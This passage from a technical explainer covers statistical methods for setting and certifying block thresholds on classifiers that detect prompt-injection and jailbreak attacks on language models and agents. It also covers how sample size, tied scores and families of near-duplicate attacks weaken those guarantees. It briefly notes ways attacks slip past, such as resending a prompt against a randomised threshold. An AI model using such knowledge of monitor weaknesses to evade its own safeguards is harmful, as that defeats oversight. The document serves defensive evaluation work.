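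In a simulation, the rule kept the protected error within its limit in at least 95% of the data sets, as it should. A second test used gene-expression data from 498 neuroblastoma patients, 176 of whom were at high risk, with both α and δ set to 10%. Across 100 random splits, the error on high-risk patients usually stayed below the limit, but there were more false alarms among the other patients. This test could check only the error on held-out samples, because the population error for real patients is unknown.

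The derivation does not depend on how accurate the classifier is. If a classifier gave every input a random score, the fifth-lowest attack score would still be a valid threshold, but the system would block about 97.5% of legitimate requests along with 97.5% of attacks. The choice of training data doesn't affect validity either. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that their closely related guarantee holds even if the training data come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration data match what the system will face. A developer can therefore train on synthetic attacks and still get a valid threshold from real ones.

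The rule needs a stronger assumption about the calibration attacks than conformal risk control does. Tong and colleagues list as a limitation that the points in each class must be independent draws from one distribution, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeability. For example, suppose a developer shuffles a fixed pool of 201 attacks, calibrates on 200 and tests on the last. Shuffling makes the test attack equally likely to have any rank, so the average guarantee holds for that test even if many of the attacks are copies of each other. The binomial calculation, however, needs the pool itself to be a set of independent draws.

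### The same threshold from a confidence bound

Many developers would instead pick a threshold, count the misses on the calibration set, and ask how high the population missed-attack rate could plausibly be. The standard exact answer is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. If *j* of *n* attacks are missed, the bound is the rate *p* at which *j* or fewer misses would occur with probability exactly δ. Any higher rate would make so few misses even less likely. With four misses in 200 and δ at 5%, the bound is 4.5%, and with five it is 5.2%.

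A developer who requires the bound to be at most 5% therefore allows four misses, the same number as under the order-statistic rule. The two methods agree for every sample size and target. The chance of seeing *j* or fewer misses falls as the true miss rate rises, so the bound is at most α exactly when P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *j*) is at most δ. Substituting *k* − 1 for *j* gives the earlier condition. Tong and colleagues calculate the same bound, without using its name, for a version of the ROC curve whose horizontal axis shows the error rate that can be certified at each threshold.

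| Rule | Misses allowed in 200 | Threshold in the example | Average missed-attack rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 10 | 0.34 | 5.5% | 58% | 8.3% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 0.33 | 4.98% | 45% | 7.7% |
| Order-statistic | 4 | 0.21 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |

The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid here even though the threshold comes from the calibration scores rather than being fixed in advance, because the order-statistic derivation treats the threshold as random. Only the rank has to be fixed in advance, and it depends only on *n*, α and δ. A developer who notices a gap after the seventh sorted score and raises the threshold to the eighth loses the guarantee, whereas lowering the threshold always preserves it.

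Bates and colleagues build a more general method on such bounds. Their classifier returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and more cautious settings give larger sets. They call this set a risk-controlling prediction set if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss is at most α. A blocking threshold is a simple case in which the set contains the label "attack" whenever the score is at or above the threshold, and the loss is 1 if an attack's set lacks that label and 0 otherwise.

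The procedure of Bates and colleagues starts at the most cautious setting, which here blocks everything, and relaxes it while an upper confidence bound on the loss stays below α. It needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried, because raising a threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks. In the running example, the bound is 1.5% for no misses, 4.5% for four and 5.2% for five, so the procedure stops at the fifth-lowest score. Bates and colleagues trace the idea to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which contain a chosen share of a population with a chosen confidence. A threshold set at an order statistic, such as the fifth-lowest score, defines a one-sided tolerance region.

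With only 200 attacks, the choice of bound affects how many misses the developer can allow. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound that Bates and colleagues discuss, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the sample rate. That is 8.7 percentage points in the running example, so the developer could not certify a 5% missed-attack rate even with no misses. The sharper Hoeffding-Bentkus bound allows three misses. The exact binomial bound allows four, and Bates and colleagues say that it should always be used when each loss is either 0 or 1.

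A bound can also allow too many misses. The textbook normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the sample miss rate, which gives an upper bound of 4.98% for six misses in 200. A developer who used it would allow six misses, and the threshold would fall short of the target block rate in 12.4% of calibration sets instead of at most 5%. The approximation is poor when misses are few, as they must be at a high block rate. For a sample with no misses, it gives an upper bound of zero, which would mean that the classifier never misses an attack.

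The exact bound no longer applies if some misses count more than others. For example, Bates and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool for brain scans that assigns a loss of 100 to missing a stroke and 0.1 to the least serious mistake. A developer could weight attacks by severity in the same way, so that the target would limit average harm instead of the share of attacks missed. For such losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that is tighter when the losses vary little.

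### An average or a high-probability guarantee?

Conformal risk control guarantees the target on average, while the order-statistic rule guarantees it with high probability. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare these two kinds of guarantee in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using monitors that read a language model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal risk control for the average guarantee and by the method of Bates and colleagues for the high-probability one. They suggest the high-probability version when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration data.

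Their main experiments limit false alarms. They used solutions to mathematics problems, where an alarm should mean a wrong answer, and two collections of harmful exchanges, one from Anthropic's red-teamers. Both methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. The average guarantee allowed a less cautious threshold, so on the mathematics problems it caught more bad outputs and caught them slightly earlier. The mathematics results cover ten runs, which is too few to check whether a method fails no more than a few per cent of the time.

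A second set of experiments limits missed detections, which is the guarantee a target block rate needs. Both methods again kept the miss rate at the required level, and false alarms were frequent when the permitted miss rate was low. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers any guarantee on missed detections. However, they ran this test only on mathematical errors, so it shows that the calibration works as the theory predicts but not how it performs on attacks. They also used the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound although every loss was 0 or 1, which made the high-probability threshold stricter than necessary. This explains part of the difference they found between the two guarantees.

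Their monitor raises an alarm if any step in a conversation looks unsafe enough, so the conversation's score is in effect the score of its most suspicious step. A developer who blocks whole conversations can apply the same rules by recording that score for each of the 200 attacks. If the developer sorted the scores of individual messages instead, the certified block rate would apply to messages rather than conversations.

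If harm is proportional to the number of attacks that get through, a developer who wants to limit expected harm needs only the average guarantee, and the stricter rule blocks more legitimate requests than that goal requires. The average guarantee is also enough when the goal covers several independent attempts. An attacker's chance of at least one success rises less than proportionally with the missed-attack rate, so a threshold that misses too few attacks lowers that chance by more than a threshold that misses too many by the same amount raises it. Good and bad calibration samples also offset each other for a developer who recalibrates every month with fresh attacks or runs dozens of separately calibrated classifiers.

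By contrast, a developer with only 200 labelled attacks will probably keep the same threshold for a long time, and every attacker will face it. If an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that misses 8% of attacks, no other calibration set will offset the error. The developer may also have to tell a regulator or a customer that this particular system blocks at least 95% of attacks. After conformal risk control, that statement would have a 45% chance of being false, even though the method's guarantee held. The running example therefore specifies a failure probability, and only the order-statistic rule, with its four misses, satisfies it.

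A developer can adapt conformal risk control by setting a stricter target. With α at 2.5% instead of 5%, *k*/201 must be at most 0.025, which again gives the fifth-lowest score. But the developer would know that 2.5% was the right figure only from the binomial calculation. Halving α would give a different failure probability with a different number of attacks.

### Tied and coarse scores

All of this assumed that no two attacks have the same score, but many classifiers produce ties. A language model acting as a judge may rate inputs from 1 to 5, and a logging system may round scores to one decimal place. With that rounding, the twelve lowest scores in the example would be:

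| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded score | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The fifth-lowest score is now 0.2. A system that blocks every request with a rounded score of 0.2 or more misses three calibration attacks instead of four. At the next available threshold, 0.3, it would miss six, which is too many. The developer therefore has to use 0.2, and the system blocks more legitimate requests than it would have with unrounded scores.

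The guarantee still holds when scores are tied. The proof by Tong and colleagues covers any distribution of scores, and the binomial formula gives the exact failure probability for continuous scores and an upper limit on it for tied ones. Let *q* be the highest threshold that misses at most 5% of attacks. With ties, more than 5% of attacks can score at or below *q*, because many may score exactly *q*. More than 5% of calibration attacks will then tend to score at or below *q*, so the *k*-th lowest calibration score is less likely to be above *q*. Bates and colleagues assume for simplicity that the missed-attack rate changes smoothly with the threshold, and say that minor modifications remove the assumption.

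For conformal risk control, tied scores likewise leave the upper limit intact but remove the lower one. With continuous scores, the average missed-attack rate is between α − 1/(*n* + 1) and α, or between 4.5% and 5% in the running example. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the lower limit only for scores without ties. With ties, the average could be far below 5%, which meets the target but blocks more harmless inputs than necessary.

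In the worst case, ties make the threshold useless. If a judge rates attacks from 1 to 5 and gives five of the 200 a 1, a threshold set at the fifth-lowest score is also 1. The guarantee is still valid, but the system blocks every request, including legitimate ones. A finer score may help if it separates those five attacks from legitimate requests with the same rating. The developer can often compute one by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Rounding can also create ties near 0 and 1 when a classifier converts a raw score into a probability, and keeping the raw score avoids this.

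Adding a tiny random number to every score, both in calibration and in use, also breaks ties. This makes the binomial formula exact again and lets the developer block only some of the inputs that share a score. However, the system may block an input at the threshold once and let it through the next time, so an attacker could succeed by resending the same prompt.

Ties also make it important whether the system blocks inputs at or above the threshold or only those above it. With continuous scores the difference hardly matters, because the chance that a future attack scores exactly 0.21 is negligible. With the rounded scores, a system that blocks only inputs above 0.2 lets through all three attacks that score exactly 0.2, so it misses six calibration attacks when the rule allows four. Typing > instead of ≥ can therefore void the guarantee. The simplest safeguard is to run the finished system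 on the calibration attacks and count how many it lets through.

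## How many labelled attacks are needed?

With fewer than 59 attacks, the order-statistic rule cannot certify a 95% block rate at 95% confidence, even if the classifier blocks every one of them. If the rule permits no misses, its binomial sum has only one term, and the condition becomes (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

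*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Target block rate | Attacks needed at 90% confidence | At 95% confidence | At 99% confidence | For control on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 9 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 19 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 999 |

The last column is for conformal risk control, which requires only that 1/(*n* + 1) be at most α. A 95% block rate therefore requires 19 attacks, with the threshold set at their lowest score. The missed-attack rate then averages 5% over calibration sets but exceeds 5% in 38% of them.

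A stricter target increases the number of labelled attacks needed much more than a higher confidence level does. Cutting the permitted miss rate by a factor of ten multiplies the number by about ten, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence increases it by only about half. Security goals that cover repeated attempts need strict targets. For example, to limit an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts to 10%, the classifier must block about 99.9% of attacks. Certifying that rate at 95% confidence takes at least 2,844 labelled attacks.

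For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the minimum number of attacks at 95% confidence is roughly 3/α. Equivalently, if a classifier misses none of *n* attacks, the 95% upper bound on its missed-attack rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For the running example's 200 attacks, the bound is 1.5%, so the developer cannot certify a block rate above 98.5% at any threshold, unless it is low enough to block everything. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3.

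### What each permitted miss costs

A developer with exactly 59 labelled attacks has to set the threshold at the lowest score among them. A higher threshold would miss at least one of these attacks, and each miss increases the number of labelled attacks needed.

| Misses permitted | Attacks needed (95% block rate, 95% confidence) | Misses as a share of the sample | Average missed-attack rate at the resulting threshold |
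|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 181 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% | 3.3% |

Allowing one miss instead of none requires 34 more labelled attacks, and allowing a fifth miss requires another 27. In very large samples, each additional miss requires about 20 more attacks, as expected when one attack in 20 may get through. The developer in the running example has 19 more attacks than four misses require and needs eight more to allow a fifth. With 1,000 attacks, the rule would permit 38 misses, or 3.8% of the sample, so most of the safety margin below the 5% limit would be gone.

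The last column shows the effect of a small sample. With 59 attacks, the certified threshold blocks 98.3% of attacks on average, and exceeding the 95% target means blocking more legitimate requests too. The threshold also depends on a single score, so two developers who each draw 59 attacks from the same source can get very different thresholds.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation, which they call Wilks's formula, to set an upper limit on a quantity such as peak temperature from a modest number of computer simulations. *Uncertainty Quantification of NEPTUN Analysis Using Wilks's Formula* compares limits based on the highest of 59 simulated temperatures with the 95th percentile of a much larger set, which was stable after about 2,000 simulations. The limits from 59 runs varied widely around that value. The paper recommends using the second- or third-highest temperature from a larger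 sample, or the full set of simulations. The equivalent for a classifier is to collect 93 or 124 attacks instead of 59.

### The chance of passing at a fixed threshold

A developer who is free to move the threshold can always certify one after collecting the minimum number of labelled attacks, because the rule gives a score to use as the threshold. But the threshold is often fixed. The developer may have set it to keep false positives tolerable and want to know whether it also blocks 95% of attacks. With 200 labelled attacks, the classifier passes if it misses four or fewer, and a good classifier can fail by bad luck.

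Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, call the chance of passing the availability of a certificate and show how to calculate it before collecting any data. Let *e*\* be the largest number of misses that the rule permits in *n* attacks, and let *r* be the classifier's true missed-attack rate at the chosen threshold. The number of misses follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and probability *r*, so

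P(certificate) = P(Binomial(*n*, *r*) ≤ *e*\*).

The target and the confidence level affect the formula only through *e*\*. The formula is exact for independent attacks. Priye and colleagues compared it with simulated pass rates for 432 combinations of settings and found an average difference of 0.07 percentage points, about what chance would produce.

| True missed-attack rate | Chance of passing with 59 attacks | With 200 | With 1,000 | Attacks needed for an 80% chance |
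|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.6% | almost 100% | 93 |
| 1% | 55% | 95% | almost 100% | 124 |
| 2% | 30% | 63% | almost 100% | 234 |
| 3% | 17% | 28% | 94% | about 600 |
| 4% | 9% | 10% | 41% | about 2,700 |

All five classifiers meet the 95% target, but with 200 attacks, one that misses 3% of attacks will fail the test 72% of the time. The developer would then have to lower the threshold or collect more attacks. Two hundred attacks are therefore too few for a classifier that misses 3%, although they are plenty for one that misses 1%.

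The same numbers apply to the order-statistic rule. Suppose the developer can tolerate the false positives only at thresholds of 0.30 and above, and the classifier misses 3% of attacks at 0.30. With 200 labelled attacks, the rule has a 28% chance of returning a threshold of 0.30 or higher.

The number of labelled attacks needed depends most on how far the true rate is from the target. Priye and colleagues show this for a related system, which acts only when it is confident enough and otherwise passes the case to a person. They certify that at most 10% of its actions are wrong, rather than that it blocks enough attacks, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. If the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying the system at 95% confidence requires 179 labelled examples. If the system must be certified for 50 groups at once, each group needs 450 examples for the same chance. With 50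 groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407.

To use the formula, a developer has to guess *r*, which they can do using attacks that play no part in certification, such as those left over from testing the classifier during development. A wrong guess does not make a certificate false, but it leads the developer to collect either too few attacks, and probably fail, or more than necessary. The developer has to set the sample size before the certification test, because adding attacks and retesting until the classifier passes would give an inadequate classifier many chances to pass by chance.

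### What existing collections can certify

Kaur applies the zero-miss formula to eight published suites of 250 to 2,100 test prompts. The formula is used there to bound the rate at which a model produces harmful output, but the arithmetic would be the same for attacks that a classifier misses. For a test with no harmful outputs to rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the suite needs 299 prompts, and seven of the eight have that many. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, which is more than any of the suites has.

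Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given true rate would pass with no failures, and calls this the false-certification probability.

| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

The column for 520 prompts matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A system that fails once in 1,000 prompts would complete AdvBench without a failure more often than not. The term "false certification" is a little unfair to a developer who reports this result properly, because 520 prompts without a failure support the true claim that the failure rate is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. The certification is false only if the developer claims a lower rate.

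The audit counts prompts without examining what they measure, so its result of seven suites out of eight offers limited reassurance. One of the seven, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, so it cannot measure how often a model produces harmful output. The eighth, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal. Kaur concedes that the suites measure different things but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all of them to support the same kind of claim. The audit assumes failure rates from published estimates rather than measuring them on the suites.

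Kaur's minimum of 299 prompts, like the 59 attacks for a 95% block rate, makes a certificate possible but not necessarily likely. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate the test is meant to rule out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure.

Showing that one system is better than another is even harder. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%. A developer might therefore have enough prompts to certify that a new classifier meets its target, but too few to show that it is better than the old one.

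Kaur proposes a second standard, based on how much a test with no failures should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator is unsure whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. Each prompt without a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995. The odds fall to half their starting value after 138 such prompts, a tenth after 458, and a hundredth after 915. Someone who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need 915 prompts without a failure. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they would need 9,204. Unlike the confidence bound, this standard depends on the evaluator's starting odds and on which two rates are compared, and a regulator may dispute these choices.

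Testing for very rare failures takes more prompts than Kaur considers feasible. Just halving the odds that the failure rate is 0.001% rather than 0.0005% takes 138,629 prompts without a failure, and Kaur puts the practical limit at 100,000. That limit is a judgement. Anthropic's red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on one system, but Kaur's argument requires independent trials, and an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run only one trial in this sense. Kaur concludes that for such rare failures developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

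Even with a large count, a reader can't calculate a failure rate if the failures and trials are in different units. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur takes as an example, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but gave only the number of prompts with a harmful response. A reader can put bounds on the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%), but not on the share of responses that were harmful, which is what users would encounter. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

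### Separate targets for each category of attack

A classifier can meet an overall block rate and still miss every attack in one category. In the running example, the rule allows four misses in 200, so if the collection holds four attacks in Zulu, the classifier could miss all of them. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general limit: if a category makes up a share *p* of all attacks, an overall miss rate of α allows a miss rate of up to α/*p* within that category. With α at 5%, the classifier could miss every attack in a category that makes up 5% or less of the total.

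A developer can instead set a target and a threshold for each category. If each of ten thresholds has a 5% chance of missing its target and the categories are independent, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 40%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of categories. For ten categories, that lowers δ from 5% to 0.5%, so the minimum is ln 0.005 / ln 0.95, or 104 attacks per category and 1,040 in total, compared with 59 for a single overall target. Most of the increase comes from needing a separate sample for each category. The correction adds only 45 attacks per category, and with 100 categories the minimum would still be 149 each.

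The 200 attacks in the running example can cover at most two categories in this way. Two categories need 72 attacks each, but three need 80 each, or 240 in total. If the 200 attacks were split evenly over ten categories, each category would have 20. Even if the classifier blocked all of them, its certified block rate would be only 77% in each category, at 95% joint confidence.

Separate thresholds also require the system to identify an input's category before applying a threshold. If it can't, the developer has to use one threshold for all inputs, and the safe choice is the lowest of the ten calibrated thresholds. The correction is then unnecessary. The shared threshold can be too high for some category only if it is too high for the category that needs the lowest threshold. Since the shared threshold is no higher than that category's own calibrated threshold, this happens at most 5% of the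 time. So 59 attacks per category, 590 in total, give 95% confidence that all ten targets are met at once. The drawback is that the hardest category determines how many legitimate requests the system blocks.

If the shared threshold is fixed in advance, the developer can likewise test each category at the full 5% level and claim to have met the target only if all ten pass. With 59 attacks per category and no misses permitted, a classifier that misses 1% of attacks in every category has a 0.3% chance of passing all ten tests. With 200 attacks per category and four misses permitted in each, the chance rises to 59%.

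### A worked study with rare categories

Rahman and colleagues set separate thresholds for different kinds of fields in an AI agent's tool calls. Tool calls are structured commands with named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email, and an attacker may use prompt injection to change these fields. Some outside influence is normal in the body of an email but dangerous in the recipient's address or a password. Each field is therefore given a role (target, credential, command, content and so on), and each role has its own threshold and limit. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced a field, and the system lets the field through if the score is low enough for its role.

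The experiments replay recorded runs of six language models under attack. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a method with a 10% limit on overall violations kept them to 2.9% but let through every attacked target field, such as a recipient or an account number. Thresholds calibrated by role let through none of these attacked fields.

Some roles have far fewer examples than others. For each role, Rahman and colleagues compare the floor, 1/(*n* + 1), with their target limit of 1%. If the floor is higher, they pool the role with other high-risk roles and calibrate one threshold for all of them. Targets had 145 to 531 calibration fields, depending on the model, so their floors were 0.2% to 0.7% and they kept their own threshold. Credentials had 0 to 22 calibration fields. Their floor, averaged over 20 random splits, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models, so Rahman and colleagues pooled them with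 targets and commands. The pool's floor was below 0.5% for every model.

In the tests, no credential violations got through. But the guarantee covers the whole pool, and credentials are such a small part of it that nearly all of them could fail while the pool stayed within 1%. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this and describe credentials as empirically controlled, not certified. All six models combined had only about 91 credential fields. By the rule of three, the lowest limit they could certify at 95% confidence is 3/91, or about 3%. Certifying 1% would take about 300 fields. A pooled guarantee also assumes that the mix of roles stays the same. If attackers target credentials more often, the pool's average will change even if the detector doesn't.

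The test used to decide which roles to pool is for control of the miss rate on average. A role with 145 fields passes at 1%, but even if no violation among the 145 gets through, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 2%. For the model with the fewest target fields, the data therefore support the average guarantee but not the high-probability one. A developer who wants the high-probability guarantee should pool any category with fewer labelled attacks than the minimum in the 95% confidence column, which is 299 for a 1% miss rate, before any correction for the number of categories.

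A developer setting a block rate also has to check whether a guarantee counts all fields or only attacked ones. The main guarantee in this study limits violations as a share of all fields in a role, including those that nobody attacked. If only 1% of fields are under attack, a 1% limit holds even when every attack succeeds. In the recorded runs, about 91% of target fields were under attack, so violations as a share of all fields and as a share of attacked fields are nearly the same. For ordinary traffic, Rahman and colleagues describe a version that calibrates on attacked fields alone. This version corresponds to a target block rate, and its *n* counts only attacked fields.

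Averaged over the six models, protection by role interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields, compared with 16.4% for the single overall limit. Agents also completed fewer tasks. When the system rejected every flagged call, they completed 9.9% of their tasks with protection by role and 27.4% with the single limit. When it restored a trusted value where one was available, they completed 25.2% and 35.0%, respectively. These figures come from recordings, in which an agent cannot try another route after a block, so live agents might do better.

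### Merging categories and sharing out the failure probability

A developer with many small categories can merge them until each group is large enough. Priye and colleagues studied which merges let a system certify the largest share of its traffic. In simulations, a planner that knew every category's true error rate could certify 15.7 percentage points more traffic on average than one that made groups of about equal size. A planner that estimated the error rates from data gained only 0.5 points, because it tended to pick groupings that looked good by chance. Proposing groupings on one part of the data and choosing between them on another recovered 6.0 points. Most of that came from having several candidates to choose from. The advantage over equal-sized groups formed in a random order was only 2.1 points on average, with a median of zero.

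Groups merged for statistical convenience may also mean nothing to the people who rely on them. When Priye and colleagues allowed groups of requests to conversational assistants to be merged only within the same scenario, the certified share of traffic fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. Merging attack categories raises the same problem. A certificate for "cyber-attacks and Zulu translations" might be easy to obtain, but a customer could not tell from it whether either was under control.

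Dividing δ unequally can also help small categories. The shares must add up to δ, and the developer must choose them without looking at the calibration scores. Suppose the 200 attacks in the running example fall into categories of 130 and 70. An equal split gives each category a failure probability of 2.5% and a minimum of 72 attacks, so the smaller one is two short. If the smaller category gets 3% and the larger one 2%, the smaller one's minimum drops to 69, and both can have a certified threshold. The larger category loses nothing, since it is allowed one miss under either split. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, the best possible division certified 3.8 points more traffic on average than an equal one. A division based on estimates from a single planning sample gained 1.1 points, and did slightly worse than an equal split in easy cases where there was little to gain.

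## What if the labelled attacks are near-duplicates, mislabelled or found by the classifier itself?

So far we have assumed that the developer's 200 attacks are independent draws from the attacks the system will face, that every label is right, and that attacks the classifier misses were as likely to be collected as attacks it catches. Real collections often break these assumptions, and we can't tell from the binomial calculation when they do.

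### Families of similar attacks

Attack collections tend to contain many variants of the same attack. A red-teamer who finds a working jailbreak applies it to other requests, and a script can rewrite one prompt hundreds of times. In the released data for one suffix attack, Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts shared the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A classifier that misses one variant will probably miss others like it, so 20 variants give less information about its miss rate than 20 unrelated attacks.

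The design effect, which comes from survey statistics, measures how much less. Suppose each family has *m* variants, each variant has probability *p* of getting past the classifier, and the misses of any two variants in a family have correlation ρ. The variance of the number of misses in a family is *mp*(1 − *p*), as for independent attacks, plus ρ*p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of variants. That makes it larger than the independent variance by a factor of

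1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

which is the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would estimate the missed-attack rate equally precisely.

If 400 prompts fall into 20 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 400 prompts then carry about as much information as 400 / 10.5 ≈ 38 independent attacks, fewer than the 59 needed to certify a 95% block rate.

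| How 400 attacks are grouped | Effective size at ρ = 0.1 | At ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 unrelated attacks | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 families of 4 | 308 | 160 | 100 |
| 20 families of 20 | 138 | 38 | 20 |
| 10 families of 40 | 82 | 20 | 10 |

Writing more variants of the same attacks hardly helps. As families grow, the effective size approaches the number of families divided by the correlation ρ, so at ρ = 0.5, 20 families count for at most 40 independent attacks. Adding eleven more families of 20 attacks each would bring the effective size to 59.

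The correlation in the formula is between misses, and the correlation between scores can be a poor substitute. Noonan (2026) proves in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that, for a threshold set from the sample, the effective size depends on whether members of a group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. He constructs pairs whose scores have zero correlation but whose positions relative to a 90% cutoff have a correlation of 0.44. Using the score correlation can also make the effective size too small. For 200 normally distributed scores in groups of four with a score correlation of 0.6, the effective size at a 5% tail is about 110, but putting 0.6 into the formula gives 71. The effective size also depends on where the threshold lies. About 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were worth 217 independent ones for estimating a median and 621 for a 95th percentile.

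The developer can estimate the design effect at a given threshold by counting the misses in each family and comparing their variance with the variance expected if misses were independent. Suppose the classifier misses 12 of the 400 attacks. The variance is about 12 times the independent value if all 12 are in one family, and less than half the independent value if each is in a different family. With so few misses, the estimate is very rough.

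Families of unequal size reduce the effective sample size further. Noonan shows that large families need more weight in *m* because they contain more pairs. The correct average is the sum of squared family sizes divided by the number of attacks, although *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats the plain average as a reasonable approximation. If one family has 210 of the 400 attacks and 19 others have ten each, the plain average is 20 but the weighted average is 115. At a correlation of 0.5, the 400 attacks provide only as much information as about seven independent ones.

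### From effective size to a valid threshold

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own miss rate drawn from a beta distribution. She warns against putting the effective size into the binomial formula, because the exact bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials and the design effect describes only variance.

Under that model, the order-statistic rule can fail much more often than it does with independent attacks. With 400 independent attacks, the rule allows 12 misses, and its threshold falls short of the 95% target in 3.6% of calibration sets. If the attacks come in 20 families of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, the same rule falls short in about 35% of sets. If all scores within a family are identical, it falls short in 36%, because the threshold is then the lowest of 20 independent scores.

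Noonan also gives a bound that holds for any dependence within families, as long as the families are independent of each other. When families are equal in size, the bound depends only on how many there are, and certifying a 95% block rate at 95% confidence takes about 600. With 20 families, it yields no usable threshold. The bound needs so many families because it rests on Hoeffding's inequality.

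A simpler method is to pick one attack at random from each family, before looking at the scores, and apply the order-statistic rule to those. Fifty-nine families are enough to certify a 95% block rate. With 20 families and no misses, the developer could certify only 86%. The developer can instead represent each family by its lowest-scoring variant. With 59 families of 20 variants each, this certifies that for at least 95% of new families, the system would block all of 20 variants collected in the same way. The threshold will be lower, but the guarantee is more useful when an attacker tries many versions of one attack.

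### Splitting and resampling by family

Families also have to stay together when the developer separates training data from calibration data, because variants of a training attack are not new to the classifier. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test collection for prompt-injection detectors, keeps all paraphrases and disguised versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. *Gate AI* (2026) groups prompts that have the same parent or very similar text, then compares the results of splitting by group and by individual prompt. The difference estimates how much of the apparent performance comes from leakage.

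Text matching finds copies but misses the same trick in new words, so a developer may need to group attacks more broadly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) grouped by source, training a classifier on all but one of a collection of data sets and testing it on the one left out. The area under the ROC curve was 0.912, compared with 0.996 when every data set contributed to both training and testing. For six data sets with official test portions, leaving out the whole data set lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. Results were better with the data set included partly because the classifier could recognise a prompt's source. A prompt formatted like those in an all-attack data set was probably an attack, whatever it asked for.

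The developer also has to resample whole families. To see how much a threshold would vary, they can draw 20 families with replacement from the original 20, pool their attacks, recompute the threshold and repeat this many times. Drawing individual attacks instead makes the threshold look far too stable. Noonan compared the two methods on 25,028 rows from 500 questions. Resampling whole questions made the spread in the share of the population below the cutoff 4.46 times as large, so the 25,028 rows gave about as much information as 1,300 independent ones. Pooling the calibration and test attacks and splitting them again at random does not reveal the problem, because both halves then contain the same families. In one published example that Noonan discusses, random re-splits gave exactly the intended 95.0% coverage on average, while the original test set gave 90.6%. He notes that clustering is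 only one possible cause of the gap.

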